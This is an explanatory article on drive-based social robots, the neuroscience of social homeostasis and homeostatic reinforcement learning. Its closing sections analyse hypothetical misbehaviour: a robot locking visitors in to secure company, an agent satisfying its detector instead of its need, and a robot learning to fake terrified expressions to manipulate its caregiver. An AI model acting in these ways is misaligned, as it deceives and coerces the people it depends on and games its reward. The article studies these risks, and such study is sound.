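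They tested the profiles with a version of the *still-face* experiment, which Edward Tronick and his colleagues introduced in 1978. A mother plays with her baby, then stops responding and keeps her face blank, then resumes playing. The blank period upsets babies and can raise their cortisol. In a variation, the mother keeps touching the baby during this period, and the baby's cortisol rises less.

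Hiolle and colleagues (2014) describe a virtual robot by Ogino and colleagues that had already reproduced part of this effect. The robot had a need for relatedness, and its pleasure dropped when the person playing the parent stopped responding, much as a baby's does.

Six women each took part in two sessions of the iCub study. In each session, the woman acted as the robot's caregiver for 20 seconds, kept a still face for 20 seconds, and then interacted freely again until two minutes were up. In one session, she touched the robot during the still period.

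The robot sat upright with a fixed smile and did not react. The experimenter described what it would have done, with lines such as "The robot stretches its arms towards you." Each woman heard about either an anxious robot or an avoidant one. Afterwards, Mongile and colleagues fed the recorded touches and expressions into a simulation to calculate what the R-cortisol of both profiles would have been.

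The still face produced higher R-cortisol in the anxious profile, and the still face with touch did so in the avoidant one. Mongile and colleagues also classed each woman as "interactive" if the percentages of time she spent touching the robot and smiling added up to more than 35. They counted an interactive woman as a match for the anxious profile and a less interactive one as a match for the avoidant profile. R-cortisol exceeded its threshold more often in mismatches. The test statistic they report is the highest possible with six people, which implies that the result went the same way for all six.

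These results provide little evidence about how people and robots affect each other. The designers had already adjusted the program on recorded stimuli until it reproduced the pattern found in studies of humans. They had also decided that touch would comfort one profile and stress the other, so it is unsurprising that R-cortisol rose in the avoidant profile when a woman touched the robot a lot. The experiment confirms that the program works as intended with people who had not helped to tune it.

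Mongile and colleagues call their study a first step. Some of the women preferred talking to the robot over touching it, but the program did not take speech into account, so the researchers planned to add speech detection. They eventually want iCub to infer a person's attachment style from its own R-cortisol and then adapt to that person, neither of which it did in this study.

### Reachy's hunger, thirst and curiosity

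Reachy, a humanoid robot from Pollen Robotics, could use sounds to ask for particular things, whereas Kismet's face did not show which need was unmet. At first, though, neither Reachy nor the person knew what the sounds meant.

Markelius, Sjöberg and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Robot Mutual Learning System with Affect-Grounded Language Acquisition*, gave a simulated Reachy three needs. A cookie satisfied hunger, a drink satisfied thirst and a teddy bear satisfied curiosity. The robot's motivation to satisfy a need depended on the need and on what it could see:

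motivation = drive + drive × stimulus intensity

If the drive is 0.4 and the stimulus intensity is 0.5, motivation is 0.6. If the drive is zero, motivation is also zero, however strong the stimulus. In Kismet, by contrast, a strong stimulus alone could keep a behaviour going.

Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training*, used a simpler rule in a larger study. Each need has a level that starts at its target of 0.5 and falls until the robot gets the right object:

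level = 0.5 × e^(−time since satisfied / τ)

motivation = 0.5 − level

The constant τ sets the rate of the fall and is 10 for thirst, 12 for hunger and 8 for curiosity. Four steps after the start, the motivations are about 0.16 for thirst, 0.14 for hunger and 0.20 for curiosity, so the robot asks for the teddy. If it gets the teddy then, curiosity returns to its target, and one step later thirst is the most urgent need.

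Reachy then says "bada", "paba" or "wada". For each need, it keeps a score for each of these babbles, and it normally chooses the one with the highest score. The person hears the sound and offers one of the three objects. The right object earns the robot a reward of 1 and the wrong one a reward of −1, and the score changes as follows:

new score = α × old score + reward

Heikkinen and colleagues give α as 5 and say that it keeps the scores from growing out of control. But with that value, three successes in a row would produce scores of 1, 6 and 31. They probably meant 0.5, which would produce 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and keep the score from ever exceeding 2.

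Learning is harder than it looks from this rule, because the robot and the person are both guessing. Suppose a hungry Reachy says "bada" and the person offers a drink. The robot lowers its score for using "bada" when hungry, although the sound might have worked if the person had guessed differently. The person learns that "bada" did not mean "drink" this time. They succeed only when they settle on the same meanings, as a mother and baby do.

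The robot could help the person through *differential outcomes training*, in which each kind of correct answer has its own result. In the 2023 version, Reachy wagged its antennae when someone satisfied its curiosity, moved its arms happily after a cookie and nodded after a drink. In the comparison condition, it chose among these movements at random. Reachy always gave the same sad response to a wrong object.

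In the pilot study by Markelius and colleagues, six adults played about 13 to 16 rounds each. The robot earned more reward on average when its gestures were distinctive, but it did not learn to use its words consistently in either condition.

Heikkinen and colleagues had 28 people complete 25 rounds in each of four conditions, which combined distinctive or random gestures with two ways of choosing a babble. Reachy either always used the babble with the highest score or explored by choosing at random on one round in ten. The table shows the average reward, leaving out the first round. Each round earned 1 or −1, so the average can be converted to the percentage of correct objects, shown in the last column. Guessing would give an average of −0.33, or 33 per cent correct.

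| Gestures | Choice of babble | Rounds 2–9 | Rounds 10–17 | Rounds 18–25 | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive | Highest score | −0.11 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 74% |
| Distinctive | With exploration | −0.20 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 65% |
| Random | Highest score | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 58% |
| Random | With exploration | −0.04 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 63% |

In the last eight rounds, people and the robot did significantly better with distinctive gestures (p = 0.017). The printed F value, 0.488, is too small for that p value and is probably a misprint for 6.488, which would agree with both the p value and the reported effect size. The evidence that exploration helped is much weaker. Heikkinen and colleagues say that it improved learning over time, but it made no significant difference to the final scores, and the best condition did not use it.

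Many participants found the task confusing or frustrating, although others called it fun. Some had trouble telling "bada" from "paba". Participants had to forget the old meanings and start again in each condition, which may have added to the confusion. One participant felt guilty towards Reachy for doing badly, as several women had after scolding Kismet.

Reachy learned something from people that served its needs, as Breazeal had wanted Kismet to do. By the end, its sounds got it the right object more often. But the needs played a small part in this. They determined which of three objects was the right one, and the robot received the same reward whether it was slightly or very hungry. A program that picked an object at random each round would have given people much the same task.

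Heikkinen and colleagues present their work as a counterbalance to recent attempts to put large language models into robots that assist people. They argue that such robots also need ways to communicate without language, including ways to express their internal needs. A language model would let Reachy say "I'm thirsty" in the first round, so the person would not have to work out what it needed, but that alone would not make the sentence true. For the robot's requests to reflect a need, some variable like Reachy's thirst would still have to determine when it asks and what it asks for.

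### Who chose the needs?

People decided what each of these robots would need and how much was enough. The robots learned about toy boxes, play mats and sounds, and one could change how readily it asked for help, but none acquired a new need or changed the target for an existing one. The anxious version of iCub came closest to Kismet's need for company, but it is also the one whose behaviour existed only in the experimenter's narration.

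| Robot | Drives or similar variables | Who set the targets | What the robot learned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo | Novelty and mastery | Designers | Tasks with toy boxes, and more general versions of some of them | Sessions alone compared with nine human teachers; no version without the drives |
| AIBO on a play mat | Arousal from unfamiliar perceptions | Designers, with a needy and an independent version | To recognise and sort what it perceived on the mat | Caregivers affected what it learned; adults gave the needy version more care and preferred it |
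| Adaptive robot of 2014 | Arousal, with calls for help that depend on the caregiver | Designers; the caregiver's responses change how much it asks for help | Features of its surroundings, and how far to rely on its caregiver | Three experiments on how robot and caregiver styles fit together |
| iCub | R-cortisol, in an anxious and an avoidant profile | Designers, who tuned it to match studies of humans | Nothing in this study | Six women with a motionless robot; R-cortisol simulated afterwards |
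| Simulated Reachy | Hunger, thirst and curiosity | Designers, at 0.5 for each need | Which babble brought which object | 28 people; up to 74% correct in the last eight rounds |

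## How do these drives compare with the human need for company?

Reachy's hunger and Kismet's loneliness were both numbers that drifted away from a target until the right input brought them back. Some neuroscientists think the brain also regulates both food intake and social contact by correcting departures from a target. If they are right, Kismet's social drive resembles human loneliness in how it works as well as in name.

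### A thermostat for company

According to Knowable Magazine's *Why we crave social interaction*, the idea grew out of an experiment neuroscientist Kay Tye published in 2016. She found neurons in the brainstem that became active when a male mouse met another mouse after a day alone. Inhibiting these neurons made the isolated mice more standoffish, and activating them made the mice more eager for company. The paper on this work, *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, suggests that the neurons help detect or close a gap between the company an animal has and the company it wants.

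Matthews and Tye (2019), in *Neural mechanisms of social homeostasis*, turned this into a general hypothesis. *Social homeostasis* is the idea that animals regulate the amount of social contact around a set point, as they regulate food. The term itself was older, and usually referred to the stable organisation of ant, termite and bee colonies. The model has three parts:

- A *detector* senses how much contact the animal is getting, and of what quality.
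- A *control centre* compares this with the set point.
- An *effector* produces behaviour that reduces the difference, such as approaching others or avoiding them.

*Individual differences in social homeostasis* explains that oxytocin, a hormone researchers associate with friendly behaviour, sometimes rises during grief or separation. This is an old puzzle, because the rise makes little sense if oxytocin simply accompanies good company. In the homeostatic model, the rise could be part of the attempt to restore contact.

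Kismet had all three parts of this loop by 1998: a face detector, a social drive and the behaviours that the drive supported. But such a loop could describe almost anything that people want and then stop wanting. To show that company works like food, experimenters need evidence that people deprived of company come to want it specifically, want it more the longer they go without, and stop wanting it once they have contact.

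### Ten hours alone

Tomova and her colleagues at MIT (2020) compared isolation with fasting in *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*. Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 40 completed the experiment. All of them lived with other people and had active social lives. On one day, each participant sat alone in a room from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. with food and puzzles. They gave up their phones and could not read fiction, because it depicts people. On another day, they went ten hours without food. A third day, with no restrictions, served as a baseline.

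After ten hours alone, 36 of the 40 participants felt lonelier than when they started. On a scale from 0 to 100, their craving for company averaged 66, while their craving for food after the fast averaged 80. The craving for company also varied more from person to person.

Each evening, the participants lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and flowers. Tomova was mainly interested in a small part of the midbrain where many neurons release dopamine, and which responds when people crave food or drugs. She and her colleagues located it in two ways, by its anatomy and by finding the spots that responded most to reward and novelty. The two methods gave different answers about company:

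| How they located the region | Response to food pictures | Response to social pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Stronger after fasting than after isolation (p = 0.002) | No significant difference (p = 0.50) |
| Response to reward and novelty | Stronger after fasting than after isolation (p = 0.001) | Stronger after isolation than after fasting (p = 0.01) |

Unexpectedly, isolation did not significantly raise the midbrain's response to social pictures compared with the baseline day, and fasting did not significantly raise its response to food pictures. The clearest change was a weaker response to food pictures after isolation. Tomova suggests that deprivation may narrow motivation by reducing the desire for other things rather than increasing the desire for what is missing.

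Her team also trained a program to tell food pictures from flowers using midbrain activity after fasting. When tested on activity after isolation, it told social pictures from flowers with 54.2 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Its accuracy on the baseline day was 53.4 per cent, which was not significantly different. A direct comparison of the activity patterns supports the analogy better. The response to social pictures after isolation was more like the response to food pictures after fasting than the response to food pictures on an ordinary day (p = 0.025).

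The participants' own reports are stronger evidence than the scans. People who spent a day alone wanted company, and those who craved food most after fasting tended to crave company most after isolation (r = 0.64). The two cravings could plausibly share a signal in the midbrain, but the evidence for this depends on which measure is used. Elsewhere in the brain the cravings looked different, even in the striatum, the main target of the midbrain's dopamine neurons.

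*Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* reports a similar pattern in people. Isolation raised their desire for contact but not their hunger, and food deprivation did the reverse. The desire for contact grew with the hours spent alone, but the effects of food deprivation were almost twice as large, so a day without company seems to affect people less than a day without food. The two needs also don't appear to share the body's hunger signal. In *Hungry for compliments?*, levels of the hormone ghrelin, which fell after a meal, were not associated with how the brain responded to social rewards or how pleasant people found them.

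### Neurons for missing company

Brain scans cannot show whether a particular group of neurons causes the wish for company. Liu, Rahman and colleagues tested this in mice at Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025). They separated adult sisters that had lived together, kept them alone for up to five days and then reunited them for ten minutes.

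In all six strains tested, mice spent more time in contact after isolation. This rebound grew with the length of isolation for up to five days, then levelled off. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. The isolated mice showed no extra interest in an object, so the rebound was not just curiosity about anything new.

Liu and colleagues then recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus involved in social behaviour. Some neurons, which they call isolation neurons, were active while a mouse was alone, stopped firing when its sister returned and started again when she left. A separate group, which they call reunion neurons, did the opposite.

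The researchers modified the neurons so that light would switch them on or off. Switching on the isolation neurons made mice seek contact even when they lived in a group. Longer stimulation before a reunion led to more contact afterwards. The mice also avoided a chamber where the light switched these neurons on, which suggests that their activity is unpleasant. Switching the neurons off reduced the rebound.

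Reunion neurons seem to signal that the mouse has had enough company. About 80 per cent of them release a chemical that inhibits other neurons, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons. Activating the reunion neurons reduced the rebound in isolated mice. If they alone limited socialising, switching them off during a reunion should have made the mice socialise for longer, but it did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method may have missed some of the neurons, or that other mechanisms also limit socialising. The evidence for need is thus better than the evidence for satiety. All of the evidence comes from female mice, often in groups of fewer than ten.

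One detail of the wiring closely resembles Kismet's. Isolation neurons have separate connections to other brain regions, which the researchers could stimulate one at a time. Stimulating the connection to the lateral habenula, a region that processes unpleasant experiences, made mice avoid a place but did not make them more sociable. Kismet's social drive also had separate connections to *socialize* and to sadness, so a programmer could have removed the robot's sad face without affecting its search for people.

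### Hungry, lonely or both?

Kismet's needs competed with each other, and Liu and colleagues found similar competition in mice. Isolated mice lost weight, and activating a connection from the isolation neurons to an appetite region made mice eat less. But *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* reports that isolated mice ate more, and that the mice that ate most showed the strongest preference for company. Tomova, Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning*, linked isolation in human adolescents to a broader pursuit of rewards.

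Tomova had anticipated both outcomes in 2020, suggesting that a short spell alone might make an adult focus on company, while long isolation, or isolation early in life, might lead to a search for substitutes. The adolescents were also isolated only briefly, so length cannot be the whole explanation, although age might still matter. Kismet had no equivalent of overeating when its social drive was unmet. A toy without a face, such as the slinky, could satisfy its stimulation drive, but its social drive would keep rising.

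### What counts as company?

Kismet treated a pattern of light and dark that moved at a suitable speed as company. Breazeal and Scassellati say that their face detector mimics some of infants' innate preferences for face-like things. The classic evidence comes from Carolyn Goren, Merrill Sarty and Paul Wu, who in 1975 moved head-shaped boards in front of 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a board with facial features in their proper places than one with the same features scrambled. John Morton and Mark Johnson later proposed that newborns have a rough innate template of a face, which directs their attention to people so they can learn what real faces look like.

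Other psychologists doubt that the template is specific to faces. In 2004, Viola Macchi Cassia, Chiara Turati and Francesca Simion showed newborns photographs of real and rearranged faces. The babies preferred an upright face to an upside-down one. They also preferred a scrambled face with most of its features in the top half to one with most in the bottom half. They showed no preference between the top-heavy scrambled face and a normal face. A general liking for top-heavy patterns would explain all three results.

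A preference for top-heavy patterns does not easily explain a 2005 finding by Teresa Farroni and her colleagues. Newborns preferred an upright face-like pattern when its features were dark on a light background, but not when the researchers reversed the contrast, even though the pattern was still top-heavy. If newborns do have a crude face template, Kismet's was fairly similar. It required the eyes to be darker than the skin around them, so Kismet would not have detected a face with reversed contrast. It would probably have missed an upside-down face too, since its detector lost people when they tilted their heads by more than about 20 degrees.

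But these experiments measured where babies looked, not whether seeing a face satisfied a need. A baby that turns towards a face may still want someone to pick it up. In Kismet, the same detector helped the robot find a person and brought its social drive back into range.

In mice, touch matters most for satisfying the need for contact. Liu and colleagues separated sisters with a perforated divider for three days. The mice could hear and smell each other but still showed as strong a rebound as mice kept alone. Blind mice behaved much like sighted ones. A drug that dulled the sense of touch made isolated mice take longer to satisfy their need for contact.

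The researchers built two tunnels, one lined with soft cloth and one bare. After a day alone, the mice ran through the cloth tunnel more often. Thirty trips through the cloth tunnel reduced their rebound, but thirty through the bare one did not. In another recording, soft touch inhibited more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and excited about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons.

The cloth tunnel played the same role for these mice as the plush cow did for Kismet. A real need for company can therefore depend on a cue simple enough for a piece of fabric to supply, so it would be unfair to dismiss Kismet's drive because a toy could satisfy it. The result may not hold for every mouse, since a less sociable strain showed no preference for the cloth.

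Touch also matters to people. Cressy, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis*, describe nerve fibres in the skin that respond to slow stroking, at about 1 to 10 centimetres per second, and increase the release of oxytocin when the touch comes from someone familiar. Kismet's social drive had no input from touch, so when five-year-old Trisha hugged the robot, the hug could affect the drive only through its cameras.

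### How much is enough?

Cressy, Tye and their colleagues define the quantity that the brain regulates as the amount of contact multiplied by its quality. An hour with a close friend would count as much as three hours with a colleague if its quality were three times as high. They give no units for quality, so the formula cannot yet predict how much company anyone needs. But it fits the common experience of feeling lonely in a crowd, which Tomova also mentions. Kismet's social drive was satisfied as long as the robot detected one face moving at the right speed.

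Kismet's social drive and the mice's need for company both grew during isolation until they reached a ceiling. Kismet then went to sleep and woke with the drive back in range, whereas the mice had to spend time with another mouse to reduce their need.

Kismet's upper limit is harder to compare. The social homeostasis model includes a surplus of contact, which should make an animal withdraw, but Tomova studied only people who had too little contact, and Liu and colleagues studied only mice that had too little. The mice gradually lost interest during a reunion, which shows that they could have enough contact, but not that more would have distressed them. Kismet became distressed when a face moved too vigorously, which is more like flinching from someone who waves their arms too close than like wanting time alone.

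### Getting used to being alone

The range of Kismet's social drive never changed, so the robot would have looked for people in the same way after an hour alone or a year switched on in an empty room. Animals seem to behave differently once isolation has lasted long enough. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* places the change at roughly two weeks in laboratory animals, but notes that researchers have no standard definition of acute and prolonged isolation. Short isolation makes animals seek company, while long isolation can make them aggressive or withdrawn. Rhesus monkeys that grow up alone show exaggerated fear when they rejoin other monkeys.

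A drive with a fixed target would not produce this reversal. Cressy and colleagues explain the reversal with a *set-point shift*. If an animal repeatedly fails to find company, its set point falls, and an amount of contact that used to be ideal now feels like too much.

A face suited Kismet when the intensity of the stimulus was between about 400 and 1600, so a calm conversation at 1000 was comfortable. If a long period alone had lowered that range to between 100 and 700 (figures invented for illustration), the same conversation would have overwhelmed the robot, and it would have turned away from the visitor despite its need for company.

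Cressy and colleagues also propose that moderate stress and variety widen the range, while monotony and trauma narrow it. Someone with a wide range can tolerate a quiet week or a crowded house without having to do anything about it. Applying the model to child development, they expect infants in hunter-gatherer societies to have higher set points, because these infants spend up to 90 per cent of their time in physical contact with someone, compared with 18 per cent in one Western sample.

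These are proposals, and Cressy and colleagues say that researchers still need to distinguish a shift in the set point from a change in the range. Withdrawal after long isolation could also have simpler causes, such as fear or a lack of social practice. The human evidence is ambiguous too. In Tomova's experiment, people who were lonelier to begin with craved company less after ten hours alone, and their midbrains responded less to social pictures. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* suggests that this is a sign of something changing when brief isolation becomes chronic loneliness. But the lonelier participants also responded less to food pictures on the baseline day, and Tomova points out that people whose reward systems respond weakly may be more likely to become lonely.

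### Does it matter who comes?

A stranger could satisfy Kismet's social drive as well as Breazeal could, because the detector responded to any face. The mice in Liu and colleagues' study were more selective. Isolated mice showed a weaker preference for new acquaintances than group-housed mice did, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a drive to return to the animal's own group. The isolation and reunion neurons also responded differently to a sister's return than to an unfamiliar female.

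Particular relationships can have lasting effects on the brain. Cressy and colleagues cite evidence that forming a pair bond lowers the density of oxytocin neurons in one part of the hypothalamus, and that separation from the partner restores it. Relationships could not change anything in Kismet. Its designers could have added face recognition and given familiar people a larger weight, but the robot would also have had to learn who was familiar.

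### Does anything depend on the drive?

A more basic objection is that Kismet's drives did not protect it from any harm. Long isolation makes animals ill, and people with few social ties die sooner, but a month without visitors would not have damaged Kismet's motors or computers. Breazeal and Scassellati compare keeping the robot's drives in range with an animal's struggle to survive, but if Kismet failed, it would at worst go to sleep.

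Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio developed the idea behind this objection in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Engineers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio ask whose goals these are. A living thing has its own goals because it must keep its body within survivable limits, and they argue that feelings are how it experiences its body's state. They therefore recommend building robots that can be harmed, with soft parts that can tear and sensors throughout those parts to detect damage. This vulnerability would give a robot a reason to care about what happens to it. They expect such a robot to have an equivalent of feeling and to cope better with unfamiliar conditions.

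One reply is that a control variable can regulate behaviour without a body at risk. A thermostat heats a room whether or not anyone would freeze. The mouse experiments support this reply well. Shining light on the isolation neurons made mice seek company when they already had plenty, and a strip of cloth reduced their need for company without providing any. In both cases, the mice's behaviour followed the signal rather than their actual situation. Tomova's participants were in no danger and knew they would be free at seven o'clock, yet most still felt lonely.

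The reply explains how a drive works from moment to moment, but not why it has one target rather than another. An animal that needs too little or too much company may starve, freeze or fail to raise young, so natural selection can act on how much company it needs. Kismet's target range also had a purpose, since it kept faces and toys at speeds the cameras could follow. But a poor range would not have harmed the robot, and only Breazeal could have noticed and corrected the mistake. If poor targets could damage a machine's body, that would provide some check on them independent of the designer. Whether such a machine would also have feelings is a separate question, and the success of the control loop is not evidence either way.

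Kismet therefore does resemble a lonely mouse in structure, but only in general terms. In both, a need grows with deprivation, pushes the creature towards a specific remedy and subsides when a simple cue arrives. Reachy's thirst had most of these features as well. If Breazeal had replaced the face template with one for traffic lights, Kismet's social drive would have risen and fallen as before, but nobody would have called the robot lonely. Its need was social only because the detector picked out faces and people treated the robot as company. The human need also depends on who the other person is and how good the contact is, and it probably changes with a lifetime of being with people or without them. Kismet was called "lonely", but it had no mechanism for these parts of the need.

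## What happens when a learning system is rewarded for satisfying its drives?

Breazeal suggested in her thesis that a drive's return to its range could serve as a reward for learning, but she never tried this with Kismet. Leonardo's drives influenced when it practised but did not supply its rewards. Other researchers have since built simulated agents that learn from their drives through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour actions that bring more reward. Such an agent has to discover how to satisfy its drives, and it may find methods that its designers did not intend.

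*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) traces the idea of rewarding a learning system for satisfying its drives to the psychologist Clark Hull, who proposed in 1943 that animals choose actions that reduce their drives. Keramati and Gutkin gave the idea a mathematical form in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), and later researchers have built on it.

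### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin describe the state of a body as a point in a space with one dimension for each thing that the body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar. Another point marks the set points. In the simplest version, D is the straight-line distance between the two:

D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

Each d is the gap between one variable and its set point. Keramati and Gutkin call D the "drive", but it combines every need, whereas each of Kismet's drives represented only one. An action earns a reward equal to the amount by which it reduces D:

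reward = D before − D after

This is a *homeostatic reward*. It is positive when the agent moves closer to balance and negative when it moves away.

A hypothetical robot needs company and rest. As with Kismet, each need has a number, which is positive when the robot has had too little and negative when it has had too much.

| Moment | Company | Rest | D | Reward since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
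| Before a visit | 800 | 600 | 1000 | – |
| After a short talk | 200 | 700 | 728 | 272 |
| After a long talk | −600 | 800 | 1000 | 0 |

The short talk relieves most of the robot's loneliness and tires it a little, so it earns a reward of about 272. If the talk goes on until the robot has had far too much company, D climbs back to 1000 and the robot loses what it gained. This gives it a reason to end the next visit sooner.

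The reward for company also depends on how tired the robot is. A fully rested robot would receive a reward of 600 for reducing its company gap from 800 to 200. If its rest gap stayed at 600, it would receive only 368 for the same change. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar effects in animals, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour.

The general formula has adjustable exponents in place of the squares and the square root. With suitable exponents, food is more rewarding to a very hungry animal than to a slightly hungry one, and the agent prefers frequent small shortages to a rare severe one.

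The value of each thing depends on the agent's state, so the agent changes goals as its needs change. According to Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, homeostasis led researchers to build learning agents that switch goals. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant closer to Kismet, in which sub-agents each learn to satisfy one need and compete to choose the next action.

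### Why later rewards must count for less

Reinforcement learning programs usually *discount* future rewards. They multiply the value of a reward one step away by a fraction γ (gamma), a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. Keramati and Gutkin show that a homeostatic agent needs this discount to stay healthy.

Suppose D is 1000. The robot can find company now, which brings D to 0 and keeps it there, or let D rise to 2000 and find company afterwards. The first plan gives rewards of 1000 and then 0, while the second gives −1000 and then 2000. Without discounting, both total 1000, so the robot has no reason to avoid the second plan, which is worse. If γ is 0.9, the first plan is still worth 1000, but the second is worth −1000 + 0.9 × 2000 = 800.

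In general, over a run with no fixed end, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the distance at the start and the other D's are the distances after each step. The agent cannot change D₀, so it can earn more only by keeping the later distances small, especially the early ones. Keramati and Gutkin prove the same result for continuous time. Without discounting, the total depends only on where D starts and ends, and an agent could come close to death along the way without losing anything.

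### Acting before the need arises

Kismet looked for company only when its social drive was already high. An agent that learns from homeostatic reward can act earlier. Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with an experiment in which animals were given the same cue each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature dropped sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

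Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent also learned to warm up at the cue, because doing so reduced the deviation that followed. Similarly, a robot whose visitors always left at five o'clock could learn to seek them out at four.

Learning by trial could take such an agent too far from its set point to recover. In another simulation, however, an agent started 30 units from its set point, chose at each step whether to move one unit up or down, and never strayed more than 40 units away over a million steps. Small deviations taught it to turn back before it reached large ones. This depends on the steps being small, so it would not protect a robot that can ruin its motors with a single movement.

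### Does a bounded need make an agent safer?

A program that earns a point for every minute of company always has a reason to gather more people and keep them longer. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that homeostatic goals avoid this problem because having too much of something lowers the score. An agent that has enough has no reason to pursue more, which reduces the incentive for extreme actions. An agent with several needs must also balance them, since extra food does not make up for a lack of water.

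The formula for discounted reward makes the first part of this argument precise. D cannot fall below zero, so the total reward cannot exceed D₀, the starting value of D. A robot whose D starts at 1000 can earn at most 1000, whether it has access to one person or a million.

The limit applies to how much company the robot seeks at one time. But the robot also has a reason to secure future company, which can lead to extreme behaviour. Suppose the robot is in balance, but nobody visits on one day in a hundred. Locking a visitor in might reduce the risk of a day without company to one in a thousand, and locking in a second might reduce it to one in ten thousand. Each precaution reduces the risk by less than the one before, but if precautions have no downside for the robot, it always has some reason to take another.

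Designers can weaken this incentive by making precautions tiring, so that the robot's need for rest eventually outweighs a small gain in security. Pihlakas similarly lists laziness among the useful traits of an agent because a lazy agent causes fewer side effects. However, a more capable robot can take the same precautions with less effort. Designers can also discount the future more heavily. With γ at 0.99, a shortage 500 steps away has less than 1 per cent of the weight of one now. But a robot that disregards distant shortages will also fail to prepare for real ones.

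### Satisfying the detector

An agent can also learn to satisfy whatever measures its need instead of the need itself. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment that separated the two in thirsty animals that had learned to press a green key for water. The experimenters made the green key useless and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight into the stomach in the other. Only the first group switched to the yellow key, although the same amount of water entered the body either way.

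Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a food or drink will help, and that this estimate is the reward. On their account, animals like saccharine because its sweetness makes them overestimate how much it will relieve their hunger. They note that their proof holds only while such estimates are right on average.

An animal that eats saccharin stays hungry because its body still lacks energy. Kismet had no separate measure of whether its social need had been met, so a version that learned to satisfy its social drive with the plush cow would no longer have been driven to seek people. Adding a second detector, for touch or conversation, would make the robot harder to fool, but a robot that can learn could also find a way to trigger that detector without a person.

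### What Breazeal meant by manipulating the caregiver

A robot that depends on people can learn to control them, even when its detector works perfectly. In her 1998 paper on regulating interaction, Breazeal describes the robot's learning task as using its communication skills "to manipulate the caretaker such that its drives are satisfied".

Breazeal meant manipulation in a harmless sense, thinking of how babies learn to make their needs understood. She wanted the robot to learn to take turns, share attention and make sounds, and to affect the caregiver's behaviour with such signals. A mother benefits when her baby learns to do this, because she wants to help and no longer has to guess what is wrong.

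A homeostatic reward, however, would reinforce any signal that led to the drive being satisfied. Suppose a robot whose social drive is slightly unmet can make a mildly sad face, which brings the caregiver in ten minutes, or a terrified face, which brings her in one. The terrified face reduces D sooner, and discounting makes an earlier reduction worth more. The robot would learn to look terrified even when its social drive was only slightly unmet, though nobody had programmed it to deceive.

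Kismet could not fake an expression, because a fixed formula set its face according to its emotional state. The formula also prevented the kind of learning Breazeal had in mind, since a robot cannot learn to use a signal it does not control. One compromise would be to keep the formula for the face and let the robot learn to use only its voice. A caregiver could then check a cry against the robot's expression.

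The upper limit of the social drive gives little protection here, because it gives the robot a reason to let the caregiver go once it has had enough but doesn't limit how the robot gets her to come. Companion apps that make people feel guilty for saying goodbye show that such signals can work on adults. A caregiver might start to ignore the robot's exaggerated signals, which would teach it to stop, but only if she could tell they were exaggerated.

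### Can programs learn when they have had enough?

These arguments assume an agent that is good at satisfying its needs. Pihlakas tested whether current learning programs can keep a need within its range. The tests use grids with a usable area of five by five squares. In the basic homeostasis test, the agent senses its own food level, gains points for eating, and loses points whenever the level is too low or too high. Other tests add a need for drink or include gold that the agent can collect without limit.

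Pihlakas tested three standard reinforcement learning methods, each with three kinds of neural network. Every agent trained for about a million steps, then played 100 test episodes of 400 steps each. Pihlakas repeated the whole procedure 100 times. For comparison, one program moved at random and another followed hand-written rules for the tasks.

The language model GPT-4o-mini was also tested. At each step, it received a text description of its surroundings and internal state and replied with a one-word action. It was shown its rewards during one practice episode of 400 steps, but not during the single test episode that followed. The table gives average scores on grids whose layout changed between training and testing.

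| Task | Random moves | Best learning agent | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food in range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink in range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Keep food and drink in range, collect gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
| Share one source of food | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

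The best learning agents and GPT-4o-mini ate almost as much as possible when there was no upper limit. When they had to keep food in range and were penalized for having too much, they did about as badly as random moves, although the hand-written rules show that the task was solvable. Training and testing on the same layout raised the best learning agent's score only to −72.91.

The averages do not show whether the agents ate too much or too little, so they are not evidence that the agents became insatiable. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024 that played each test once, and stronger models might do much better. The agents in the homeostasis tests had no supplier to control, so a good score would not have settled the objections about securing company or manipulating a caregiver.

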